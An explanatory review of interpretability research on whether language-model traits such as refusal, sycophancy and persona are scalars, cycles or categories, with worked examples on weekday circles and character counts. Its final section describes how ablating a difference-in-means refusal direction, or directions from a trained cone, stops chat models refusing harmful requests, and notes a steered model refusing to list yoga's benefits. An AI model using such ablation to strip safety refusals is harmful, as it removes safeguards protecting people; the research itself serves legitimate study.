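# How language models represent refusal, sycophancy, persona, honesty and confidence: scalars, cycles or categories

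## What a scalar, a cycle and a category would look like inside a model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on a large amount of text to produce a base model, then train it further to behave as an assistant, which is called post-training. The resulting assistants refuse some requests, sometimes agree with a user who is wrong (sycophancy), keep up a character, and express more or less confidence in their answers. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside these networks and look for the internal counterpart of each of these traits.

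Much of that work treats a trait as one graded quantity, like temperature. Researchers find a direction in the model's internal activity, push along it, and get more or less of the trait. But a trait could instead be cyclic, like the hours on a clock, or come in separate states, like the suits in a pack of cards. One word, such as "honesty", might also cover several quantities that vary independently. The difference matters in practice because a model can be made slightly less sycophantic only if sycophancy comes in degrees.

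### Activations, directions and the operations on them

As a model processes text, each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In Gemma-2B, a small Google model, an activation has 2,048 entries, so it is a point in a 2,048-dimensional space. The residual stream is the running activation that each layer reads from and adds to. After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the final activation with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary, which gives each token a raw score, or logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by their sum.

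A direction is a line of movement in this space, given by a vector v. The usual recipe for finding one starts from two sets of prompts, for instance harmful and harmless requests. Researchers record the activation at the last token of each prompt, average each set, and subtract:

v = (mean activation on examples with the trait) − (mean activation on examples without it)

This is the difference in means. To compare two directions, researchers use cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

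A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from an activation h using the score w·h + b. The weights w and offset b are learned from labelled examples. A common measure of a probe's performance is AUROC, the probability that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Probes only read. Two other operations change the activation while the model runs. Steering adds a multiple of the direction,

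h' = h + αv,

where α is the steering strength. Ablation removes the part of the activation that lies along the direction. For a v of length 1,

h' = h − (h·v)v.

For an activation h = (3, 4) and a direction v = (1, 0), steering with α = 2 gives (5, 4), and ablation gives (0, 4). Steering shifts every activation by the same amount, while ablation removes whatever component each activation has along v, so that component becomes zero.

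These uses are easy to confuse. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point to the work on refusal as a single direction, which adds a difference-in-means vector at its full length but rescales it to unit length before projecting it out, so the vector's original length matters only when it is added. They also show that a probe and a steering vector are different kinds of object, even though a computer stores both as lists of numbers. Suppose both equal (1, 1), and someone multiplies the first coordinate of every activation by ten, which loses no information. The steering vector becomes (10, 1), while the probe must become (0.1, 1) to give the same readings, and their cosine similarity falls from 1 to 0.2. So a probe that reads a trait well may be a poor direction for steering it, and cosine similarity depends on the choice of coordinates.

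### The linear representation hypothesis

The dial picture relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. This wording comes from Elhage and colleagues (2022). *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted two new papers using the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025. The intuition is older. In early word models, the step from "king" to "queen" was roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman". How well this pattern held depended on the test. GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, got 75% on one set of such analogies and under 30% on a larger one.

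The hypothesis comes in a strong version (all features are directions) and a weak one (some are). The strong version is false, because researchers have found features with other shapes, such as the circle that represents the days of the week in several models. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, as Lee and colleagues point out, because a defender can always say that a counterexample isn't one of the features it covers. They propose that every claim specify one model, layer, feature and dataset. An experiment on a small network trained on Othello moves shows why the feature needs to be specified. Researchers first tried linear probes for black and white pieces, which reached only 62–75% accuracy. Linear probes for "my piece" and "your piece" later reached 99%, which showed that the network did represent the board linearly.

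The survey cites work on Qwen 2.5 7B and LLaMA2 13B that found linear representations of refusal, sycophancy, truthfulness and other traits. In a 28-layer model, probing and steering both worked best at the fifteenth layer. These results support the hypothesis, but people tend to read more into it than it states.

A probe can read a representation that the model does not use. Lee and colleagues distinguish forming a representation, which probes test, from using it, which only interventions such as steering and ablation can test. Yao and colleagues note that a linear feature can have more than one dimension, occupying a subspace, the flat region spanned by several directions.

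Most important here, the hypothesis is silent about the values in between. In its additive form it writes an activation as

h = b + x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …,

where each W is a feature's direction and each x says how much of that feature is present. The formula puts no restriction on x. It could take any value from 0 to 10, or only 0 and 10. Two tight clusters with nothing between them are perfectly linear in this sense. The formula also leaves room for a very large number of features: *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that it can be exponential in the number of neurons, even if every feature has to be readable by a linear probe. Room for that many directions is room for several under one everyday name.

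### Three tests

A scalar representation encodes a trait as one graded quantity, with meaningful values between the extremes. A cyclic representation orders values around a closed loop, so moving far enough in one direction returns to the start. A categorical representation has separate states with no meaningful values between them. The three should differ in where graded inputs land, whether natural text fills the space between the extremes, and how behaviour changes as one moves through the representation. The table also covers the case where one name refers to several directions.

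| Shape | Graded inputs | Space between extremes | Behaviour as one moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | Land in order along a line, which may bend | Natural text fills the line | Passes through every intermediate level |
| Cycle | Land in order round a loop, last beside first | Natural text fills the loop and leaves its middle empty | Runs through the values and comes back |
| Category | Land in one of a few clusters | Mostly empty | Stays put, then changes state |
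| Several directions | Land on different lines, depending on the kind of example | Each kind of text fills its own line | One push changes some kinds of example and not others |

None of these tests is reliable on its own. Testing with graded inputs requires a grading from outside the model, such as human ratings of how dangerous a request is. A gap between clusters may come from the dataset, because researchers who collect only flagrant and innocent examples will find nothing in between, however the model represents the cases they left out.

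Movement is the trickiest because the result depends on the path. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested Llama 3.1 8B on short questions whose answer was an age or a letter of the alphabet, and on two cyclic tasks. They averaged the activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. This curve is a simple manifold, a possibly curved line or surface on which a set of activations lies. They then moved the activation from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line.

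Steering along the curve moved probability smoothly through neighbouring answers. Steering in a straight line made it jump between answers that are not neighbours, and sometimes, near the midpoint, unrelated words together got more probability than any single answer. Distance along the curve had a correlation of 0.999 with the distance between the model's output distributions, for both ages and letters. For straight-line distance, the correlation was only 0.71 for letters and 0.36 for ages. Age is a clear example of a scalar, yet straight-line steering made it behave like a category. A jump under straight-line steering is therefore weak evidence of separate states until someone has also tried steering along a path through the regions where natural activations lie.

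The prompt can change the shape too. In *Context Is King*, David and Fomin (2026) gave models meaningless tokens and described a family tree linking them in the prompt. In the 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma, distances between the tokens' activations followed depth in the tree, with a rank correlation of about 0.9 for a two-level tree and 0.73 for a four-level one. The 2-billion-parameter version formed no such tree. A shape found with one prompt in one model should therefore not be treated as a fixed property of the concept.

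### A scalar on a curved line

The best-documented case of a bent scalar is a character count, not a personality trait. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, handles text with a fixed line width. To predict a line break correctly, the model needs the number of characters already on the line, but its input is a series of tokens with no visible layout.

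A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 predicts the character count with an R² of 0.985, meaning that it accounts for 98.5% of the variation, but this doesn't show that the model represents the count along a single direction. Gurnee and colleagues also averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and examined how the 150 averages were arranged, using principal components, which are the directions along which a set of points varies most, in decreasing order of variation. Points on a straight line would need only one component, but these needed six to capture 95% of their variation, and they traced something like a helix in the first three.

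The two findings are compatible. The count is still one quantity, with a place for every value and neighbouring values side by side, but those places lie along a curve instead of a straight line. Similarly, the steps of a spiral staircase follow a curve, but height alone identifies each step.

Bending the ray into a curve in a few dimensions keeps neighbouring counts apart while their activations stay similar in length. On a straight ray, each of 150 counts would have to sit some minimum distance beyond the last, so the activation for 150 would be much longer than the activation for 1. Networks work poorly with such large differences in length, and their normalisation steps shrink them anyway. The bend also helps the network compare the count with the width of the line. Certain attention heads (components that move information between tokens) rotate the curve for one quantity until it aligns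 with the curve for the other at a small offset, so the match is strongest just before the line runs out. With two straight rays, the same operation would only multiply two numbers, and the product would rise steadily with no natural threshold.

Interventions confirmed that the model uses the curve. Ablating the subspace had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the average activation for the true count with the average for another count, only within the six dimensions, changed where the model broke the line.

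The same character counts also appear as a family of ten learned features, each active over a range such as 35–55 or 45–65 characters. Gurnee and colleagues found them with a relative of the sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned features, called latents. Someone studying traits who saw only these features might wrongly report ten categories. They might also wrongly treat two levels of a quantity as opposites because the cosine between their vectors is negative. As two counts move apart, the cosine falls below zero and then climbs back above it, a side effect of packing a long curve into few dimensions.

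### Categories at the corners of a simplex

Categories would form a simplex, the simplest shape with a given number of corners (a segment for two, a triangle for three, a tetrahedron for four). Each category would sit at its own corner, so a straight path between two categories would never pass through a third, whereas on a scalar the path from low to high passes through medium. Theory gives some reason to expect this arrangement. As *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) recounts, Papyan and colleagues showed in 2020 that networks trained to classify end up with their classes at the corners of a simplex in the final layer, and later work extended the result to language models by treating next-token prediction as a kind of classification.

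Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, worked this idea out for word meanings at the last layer. Under their strict definition of a linear representation, adding the vector for "animal" must raise the probability that the next word is an animal without changing anything else, including the relative odds of different animals. Every animal word must therefore have the same score along the vector, because if "dog" scored higher than "cat", adding the vector would also favour dogs over cats. Every other word scores zero. A set such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish then forms a shape with one corner per member, which the paper proves is a simplex for natural categories. The vector for "animal" is also perpendicular to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "bird".

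Training is unlikely to produce exact equality, so Park and colleagues looked for approximate equality in Gemma-2B and LLaMA-3-8B. They took 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. For each category, they estimated a vector from 70% of its words and measured the remaining 30% on a scale where the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for everything else. For the nouns in Gemma, held-out words scored near 1 and random words near 0. When they shuffled the word vectors, the held-out words scored about 0.

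*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* raises a serious objection to this geometry. It repeated the analysis with categories made of random, unrelated objects and got simplices again. Animal words formed them even when random numbers replaced the trained word vectors. The directions for joy and sadness came out perpendicular, though one would expect them to be opposite. The high number of dimensions explains these results. Two random directions in n dimensions have a typical cosine of about 1/√n, which is 0.02 for Gemma's 2,048 dimensions. Nearly all directions are therefore close to perpendicular, and a handful of arbitrary points will form a simplex unless something prevents it.

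This objection seems right about the pictures, so a triangle in a plot of traits is weak evidence that they are categories. It is weaker against the held-out words, because there is no reason for unseen members of a nonsense category to land near 1, and the shuffled control shows that they don't. A simplex also has an interior, where mixtures of the corners would lie. The representation is categorical in the sense used here only if natural text leaves that interior mostly empty, and a plot of category averages can't show whether it does.

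### Why a contrast always yields one direction

The objection applies beyond simplices. Subtracting one average from another gives a single vector, whatever arrangement the averages came from. The two ends of a straight scalar give a direction, but so do the two ends of a helix, two corners of a tetrahedron, or two opposite points on a circle. On a clock face, the contrast between twelve and six is a vertical line. Three o'clock and nine o'clock both project onto its midpoint, so a researcher with only that contrast would give these two opposite hours the same neutral value.

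A difference in means can also hide several directions that share one name. Suppose a trait comes in three kinds, each a step of length 1 along its own perpendicular direction, and the examples contain equal numbers of each. The difference in means is then (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). It has a cosine of 0.58 with each of the three true directions, and steering along it increases all three at once, so the trait looks unified. Ablating this direction leaves each kind at 82% of its original length. Detecting the mixture requires estimating a direction for each kind separately and comparing them, or training a probe on one kind and testing it on another. Lee and colleagues give the example of "gender", which some work uses to mean the step from "king" to "queen" and other work uses to mean biased associations in sentences about a nurse. These two meanings may not share a direction. A circle also needs more than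 one dimension, but its coordinates constrain each other, while the three kinds here can vary independently.

Even meaningless groups can produce concept vectors that look valid. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* divides six letters into two invented classes, "bleggs" and "rubes", and derives such vectors for both. Probes are often trained on fewer examples than there are dimensions. A probe can then generally fit any labelling of its training data, even an arbitrary one, so only testing it on held-out examples can show whether it found a real distinction.

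A wide separation between the groups does not guarantee control either. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relation between how far apart the two groups were and how well steering worked.

### How a smooth scalar can look like a switch

Even with a good direction and a sensible path, behaviour is a distorted view of the representation, because the output stage bends it. Suppose that an internal score s moves in even steps through −3, −1, 1 and 3, and that the model chooses between refusing and complying. With two options, softmax reduces to the logistic function,

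rate of refusal = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)),

and the four scores become rates of 5%, 27%, 73% and 95%. Equal steps inside give unequal steps outside: 22 points, then 46, then 22. If later layers triple the scores to −9, −3, 3 and 9, the rates are 0.01%, 5%, 95% and 99.99%, and nearly all of the change falls in one step. An observer who saw only the behaviour would report a switch. The score was an even scalar throughout.

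Real steering seems to work much like this. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives, for a simplified language model, that steering with strength α reweights each token's probability by exp(αM), where M measures how strongly the token is associated with the target concept. Equal increases in α therefore add equal amounts to the log-odds between two tokens (the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities), which is s in the example.

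Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested the pattern on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked the model whether it would say given statements and scored the answers for personas such as narcissism and psychopathy. They pushed the model towards each persona with up to 128 examples in the prompt and by steering with a difference-in-means vector. The paper treats the two effects as adding in log-odds, and the fitted predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's probabilities at steering strengths left out of the fit, averaged over five personas. Near the tipping point, a slight change in either control flipped the behaviour, so a smooth law can produce sudden shifts. The fit covers only outputs, though, and doesn't establish that activations from natural text fill the range between the neutral state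 and the persona.

Plotting log-odds instead of rates removes the bend, so the four points above fall on a straight line. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) does nearly this in its response curves, which show how strongly a behaviour appears at each steering strength. It plots the mean difference between the logits of two answers at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5.

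Averaging across prompts introduces the opposite error, making a set of switches look like a dial. Suppose ten prompts each flip outright from compliance to refusal, one at strength 1, the next at 2, and so on up to 10. The average refusal rate rises by 10 points at each step, although no single prompt changes gradually. Averages also hide inputs that move the wrong way, so the same work separately reports the share of inputs on which steering lowered the score it should have raised. Distinguishing a dial from a set of switches requires a curve for each prompt.

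## Days of the week as the test case for circular representations

The day of the week is the most closely studied cycle in language models. Although it is not a behavioural trait, it is easier to study than one because it has exactly seven values in a known order, each usually a single token. Researchers agree that models arrange the seven days in a circle, but disagree about whether the points between adjacent days mean anything. Their dispute shows how much evidence it takes to establish a cycle.

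### Finding the circle

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test for features that need more than one dimension. A pair of coordinates counts as a genuine two-dimensional feature only if no rotation splits it into parts that are statistically independent, like latitude and longitude, or parts that never occur together, like breeds of dog. Points on a circle pass this test because the horizontal coordinate limits the vertical one to at most two values, and most points have nonzero values for both.

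Engels and colleagues searched for such features with sparse autoencoders. Two latents could span the plane of a circle, but both would have to be active for nearly every point, which training penalises, so the autoencoder tends to learn many similar latents for the same plane. They therefore grouped latents by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results. In GPT-2, a small early OpenAI model, one group showed the days in calendar order around a circle. They had spotted this group by eye, but their numerical tests later ranked it 9th out of 1,000. Months and the years of the twentieth century also formed circles. The circles usually appear in the second and third principal components. The first component measures how strongly the whole feature is active, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

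To find out whether models use their circular representation of the days of the week, researchers gave them 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 right and Llama 3 8B got 29. GPT-2 got only 8, about what guessing would give, even though it also represents the days in a circle.

In the two larger models, Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map from the activation at the day's token to the point (cos 2πd/7, sin 2πd/7), where d is the number of the day. To change Monday to Thursday, they replaced Monday's point in that plane with Thursday's and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a Thursday prompt. In Mistral, they also tried points from the centre out to twice the circle's radius, and the answer depended mainly on the angle.

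The plane therefore encodes which day is in the prompt. That doesn't mean the model adds days by moving around the circle, and Llama-3.1-8B apparently doesn't. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that this model adds in ordinary base ten. At layer 18, it computes "six months after August" as 6 + 8 = 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. When they copied the part of the activation that holds the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered February. When they copied in the other direction, the model answered an addition prompt with 14, or sometimes 114, and never a month. The model uses the same mechanism for weekdays and hours. A circle for the day in the question exists at that day's token across the layers, but a circle for the answer appears reliably at the final token only around layers 22 to 25, after the model has done the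 sum.

### How text statistics produce a circle

The circle seems to come from which words appear together. *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, which describes weekday experiments by the interpretability company Goodfire, notes that "Monday" appears with "Sunday" and "Tuesday" more often than with other days. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied months in more detail. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, they recorded which of 10,000 common words occur together in passages from Wikipedia. January occurs with December and February more often than with August, and a principal component analysis of the records puts the months in a circle without any neural network. A small network that compressed each record to 1,000 numbers learned the same circle. Compression favours this arrangement because related words can share directions, so "December" helps the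 network reconstruct "Christmas". When the network could use enough numbers for each record, it gave each month its own perpendicular direction and the circle disappeared.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the circle mathematically. Let Pᵢⱼ be how often words i and j appear near each other, and let Pᵢ and Pⱼ be their overall frequencies. Simple word-embedding models learn vectors whose dot products approximate

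Mᵢⱼ ≈ log(Pᵢⱼ / (PᵢPⱼ)),

which is positive when two words meet more often than chance. Suppose that for two months this number depends only on how far apart they are in the year. Each row of the 12-by-12 table is then the row above it, shifted by one place. The principal components of any such table are waves: a cosine and a sine that go round once a year, another pair that go round twice, and so on. In Wikipedia, co-occurrence falls off roughly exponentially with distance in time. For many evenly spaced words, the wave that goes round n times then has the size

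aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²)),

where σ measures how slowly co-occurrence fades, in units of half a year. With σ = 1, the once-a-year wave is 1.9 times as large as the twice-a-year wave. The two largest components give month m the coordinates (cos 2πm/12, sin 2πm/12), which is a circle, and the faster waves add ripples. For a sequence that doesn't close, such as historical years, the same reasoning gives an open, rippled curve, much like the one for character counts.

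The predicted shapes matched both word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and activations in Gemma 2 2B. When Karkada and colleagues erased the months' co-occurrences with each other, embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still showed the months in order around the circle, because words such as "ski" and "beach" also vary with the season. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order, but number words did not. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to other kinds of symmetry, with the month circle as one case. Karkada and colleagues tested months, years and US states but not weekdays, so applying the derivation to weekdays is a reasonable extension of their work.

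The derivation requires only a list of words and a table of how often they occur together. It produces a circle of points whether or not the model has any state between January and February, so a ring-shaped plot can't show that the model represents a continuous range of values around the circle. Prieto and colleagues make a related distinction between features that detect which word is present and features that encode a number, such as an angle. The month circle in their own network comes from features that detect words. Circles that encode numbers appear in small networks trained on modular addition, where the data contain no correlations that could produce them.

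### Steering along the curve

Wurgaft and colleagues made the strongest case that the ring is more than an arrangement of points. They asked Llama 3.1 8B a set of 49 questions about weekdays, such as "What day is two days after Monday?". They took the layer 28 activations at the last token of each question, reduced them to 64 principal components, and averaged them for each answer. As with ages and letters, they then fitted a curve through these averages, or centroids. The curve is a closed spline, built from short polynomial pieces, that passes through all seven centroids.

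They fitted a second spline to the model's outputs. For each question, they took the probabilities of the seven days and put everything else into an eighth category, "other". They averaged these distributions by answer, took square roots, and drew another closed curve through the results. Taking square roots makes ordinary distance proportional to the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions p and q:

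d(p, q) = √(½ Σ(√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²).

The distance between two output distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no overlap. The outputs also form a loop, because a model that answers Friday gives most of the remaining probability to Thursday and Saturday.

Distances along the two curves had a correlation of 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months. With straight-line distances between the activations, the correlations fell to 0.89 and 0.53. The weekday result is less conclusive than 0.99 suggests. Seven centroids give only 21 pairs, so Wurgaft and colleagues added four points between each pair of days, interpolated from the fitted splines rather than taken from the model. The correlation shows that the two loops space the days in similar proportions, but not that the model has meaningful states between days.

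Steering is a better test because it runs the model at the in-between points. Steering from Monday to Thursday gave the same result as for ages and letters: probability passed through Tuesday and Wednesday in order along the curve, but jumped between non-neighbouring days on the straight line. Wurgaft and colleagues also scored how far each path's outputs strayed from the output curve. Curved steering scored 0.34 for weekdays and 0.36 for months, while straight steering scored 0.93 and 1.09.

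Simple geometry explains much of the difference. Put the seven days on a circle of radius 1. Neighbours are 360°/7 = 51.4° apart, so Monday and Thursday are 154.3° apart. The midpoint of the straight line between them lies at a distance of

cos(154.3° / 2) = cos(77.1°) ≈ 0.22

from the centre. Tuesday and Wednesday, the nearest days, are 0.81 away from it, and Saturday, the farthest, is 1.22 away. The point isn't close to any day. Even if the model used only the angle, Tuesday and Wednesday would take up just the middle 29% of the straight path, compared with two-thirds of the arc. Between neighbouring days, the midpoint is 0.90 from the centre and the straight line almost follows the circle, so the choice of path matters most for large moves.

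Straight-line steering replaced the whole activation, while curved steering replaced only the 64 components and kept the rest of the original. This difference may explain some of the disruption on the straight path. A reverse experiment partly avoids the problem. Wurgaft and colleagues started from the straight line and searched for activations that would make the outputs follow the output curve. The resulting path bent towards the activation curve, with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line.

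### Seven states arranged in a ring

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, accept that the days form a circle and build the curve in much the same way, but they question whether points on the curve between two days mean anything. The fitting procedure draws a spline across the gap between days whether or not the model ever produces activations there.

They first steered at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B, moving the activation of the day's token around the ring in equal increments. Their main prompts were statements such as "On Monday, she missed her train", because a question that demands a day as its answer might itself force the output into seven categories. Later layers and the output changed little when the activation was near a day and a lot when it was between days, so the response was stepped rather than smooth.

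They also measured sensitivity, meaning how much a tiny change at layer 2 alters the activation at layer 28. Sensitivity had seven minima, one at each day, which extended inside and outside the ring like the spokes of a wheel. Earlier research had found low sensitivity around activations that models produce naturally, so Gupta and colleagues take the pattern as a sign of seven natural states with unnatural regions between them.

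The size of the effect depends on the model and the measure. For small changes along the ring, Llama was 3.7 times as sensitive at points between days as at the days themselves, Mistral 7B 6.7 times, and GPT-2 XL 1.3 times. When the measure combined all directions, the ratios fell to 1.12, 1.30 and 1.01. The seven-spoke pattern is therefore modest in Llama and nearly absent in GPT-2 XL. Part of the pattern comes from the scores for the day names, but a weaker version remained after Gupta and colleagues excluded those names from the output.

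Gupta and colleagues' more persuasive experiments look for something that could fill the gaps between days, most obviously time of day. Engels and colleagues had noted that the days cluster at the corners of a heptagon with nothing between them, but had then found that "very early" moved a day's activation towards the previous day and "very late" moved it towards the next. Gupta and colleagues repeated this with 22 clock times, in sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}." The activations shifted in the expected direction, but by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. If the ring ran continuously through the week, 24 hours would span about 51°, and midnight would lie about 26° from noon. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

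They then steered prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and measured the hour the model predicted. Moving halfway to the next day along the ring changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Moving the same distance along a separate early-to-late direction changed it by one to two hours. Llama therefore does represent clock time, but along an axis almost perpendicular to the plane of the ring. This is the strongest evidence in the paper because the second result shows that the method was strong enough to change the hour.

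A point between two days might instead reflect the model's uncertainty about which day is meant. To test this, Gupta and colleagues used sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", varying the balance between the two days. As the balance became more even, activations moved inward along one day's spoke rather than round towards the other day. For days two apart, the average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius, while the angle to the nearest spoke barely changed. Averaging these activations would give a point in the gap between the spokes, although most of them lie near one spoke or the other.

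Wurgaft and colleagues had also found uncertainty outside the curve connecting the days. In Llama 3.1 70B, questions that added more days made the model less certain, and grouping the questions by the number of days added gave a series of circles that formed a rough cylinder. Both results suggest that certainty varies separately from the day. However, Gupta's two clusters overlapped too much to separate cleanly for neighbouring days, where an in-between value would make the most sense.

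Finally, Gupta and colleagues analysed 32,799 excerpts of natural text from a large collection of web pages, each ending in the name of a day. Some raw activations fell in the gaps between days, since those for a single day had a typical spread of 0.65 ring radii and neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart. The researchers then replaced the day in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven versions. The spread fell to 0.23, leaving seven separate clusters. Most of the original scatter had come from context that shifted all seven days together, which doesn't help distinguish one day from another. The gaps are empty only when each day's position is measured relative to the other six in the same context.

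### Why steering at layer 28 looks smoother

The smooth transitions that Wurgaft's team found are compatible with the steps that Gupta's team found, because the two teams intervened at different depths. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so little processing remains after layer 28, and the output scores follow the activation fairly directly. As the activation moves from Monday's point to Tuesday's, Monday's score falls and Tuesday's rises. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that change gradually, from 90% Monday and 10% Tuesday, through 50% each, to 10% Monday and 90% Tuesday.

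After layer 2, many more layers can reshape the difference. For example, suppose x is the position between Monday (0) and Tuesday (1), and each later stage replaces x with 3x² − 2x³. A point that starts at 0.3 moves to 0.22, then 0.12, then 0.04. A point that starts at 0.7 reaches 0.96 after the same three stages. Each stage is smooth, but three in a row produce something close to a switch. The measurements fit this account, since the contrast between the days and the gaps grew steadily through the later layers.

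The two teams also steered at different tokens. Gupta and colleagues repeated their test on Wurgaft's questions. Steering the day in the question at layer 2 produced stepwise changes, while steering at the answer position at layer 28 produced a smooth one. Steering the day in the question produced the correct answer about 70% of the time up to layer 14 and never by layer 22. Steering at the answer position never produced the correct answer before layer 18, but did so 83% of the time at layer 31. This agrees with Feucht's finding that the model does the sum at layer 18 and forms a circle for the answer some layers later. Wurgaft's curve therefore passes through answers the model is about to give, while Gupta's layer-2 curve passes through days it has just read.

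A smooth change in the output is also weaker evidence for a continuous ring than it looks, because an output of 50% Monday and 50% Tuesday is a mixture of two categories rather than a time between them.

Wurgaft and colleagues can still claim that the order of the days around the ring is real, and that following the curve near the output gives better control than cutting across it. Neither claim requires the points between days to have a meaning. Gupta and colleagues have good evidence that these points do not represent time of day, and weaker evidence that they do not represent uncertainty. Their sensitivity result is the weakest part of their case, because the spline may cross unnatural regions that another curve would avoid and, as they acknowledge, low sensitivity is not an established marker of natural states. They also tested only one concept, which has discrete values, and a continuous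 one such as colour could give different results.

On this evidence, the days of the week are best described as seven categories in a cyclic order. A circular arrangement does not by itself show that the scale is continuous, and the same caution applies to the circle reported for emotions and to curved steering of behavioural traits. Traits such as refusal and sycophancy are also harder to test, because they have no set of values whose order is known in advance, as the days of the week do. Wurgaft and colleagues leave both traits to future work.

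## Refusal as one direction, a cone of directions, or one direction per reason

Refusal looks like the simplest behavioural trait because a chat model either answers a request or declines it. Pushing the model's activations along one direction can make it decline requests it would otherwise answer. Later work found many directions with this effect, which could correspond to separate mechanisms, separate reasons for refusing, or different wordings of the same refusal.

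### The single-direction claim

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference between the mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They measured these activations at the few fixed template tokens that chat formats place between the user's instruction and the model's reply. This gave one candidate vector for each layer and template token, and they kept the one that controlled refusal best with the least effect on other behaviour.

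They then tested whether the direction was necessary by ablating it while the models processed 100 harmful instructions, nearly all of which the models had refused before, and refusal rates fell. They tested whether it was sufficient by adding the vector while the models processed 100 harmless instructions, and the models began to refuse. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying it "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

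Together the tests show that one direction can control refusal, but they don't rule out others, because the team picked the best candidate for each model and did not look for a second. The harmful prompts all raised safety concerns, so the result doesn't cover refusals made because a request is incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. The direction also wasn't always necessary for refusal. With its default system prompt, which contains explicit safety guidelines, Llama-2 70B complied with only 4.4% of harmful requests after the team removed the direction.

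The tests also don't show whether refusal comes in degrees or is either on or off. In each test, the direction was either added at full length or absent, and the team counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry".

### Many directions for one kind of refusal

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for other directions with the same effects. They started from a random direction and adjusted it by gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, until it met two criteria. Adding more of it should make refusal steadily more likely, and ablating it should stop the model refusing harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones.

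They then looked for whole regions of such directions. A concept cone of N dimensions is the set of all vectors

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ ≥ 0 and at least one above 0,

where the b's are perpendicular vectors of length 1 and every r in the set has both properties. In two dimensions, the cone is the quarter of a plane between two perpendicular arrows. In three, it is like the corner of a room. No λ can be negative, because a step backwards along one arrow could cancel the effect of the others.

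Wollschläger and colleagues trained cones of increasing dimension on Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models and tested each cone with 256 random directions from inside it. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model, but quality fell as the dimension rose, and the weakest sampled directions had less control over refusal. Larger Qwen models supported higher dimensions better, perhaps because activations in the 14-billion-parameter model have 5,120 entries, against 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter one, which leaves more room for perpendicular directions. In Gemma 2 2B, adding dimensions beyond four brought no further benefit.

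A model can have a cone of refusal directions and still make a single decision. Suppose a model refuses whenever h₁ + h₂ is greater than 4. A harmful request with activation (3, 3) has a sum of 6, so the model refuses it. Ablating either direction reduces the sum to 3, and the model complies. Adding 5 along either direction makes the model refuse a harmless request at (0, 0). Both directions therefore pass both of Arditi's tests, and they are perpendicular, but the model's decision depends only on the sum. Dividing the sum among more directions would make each one matter less, which would explain why higher-dimensional cones work less well.

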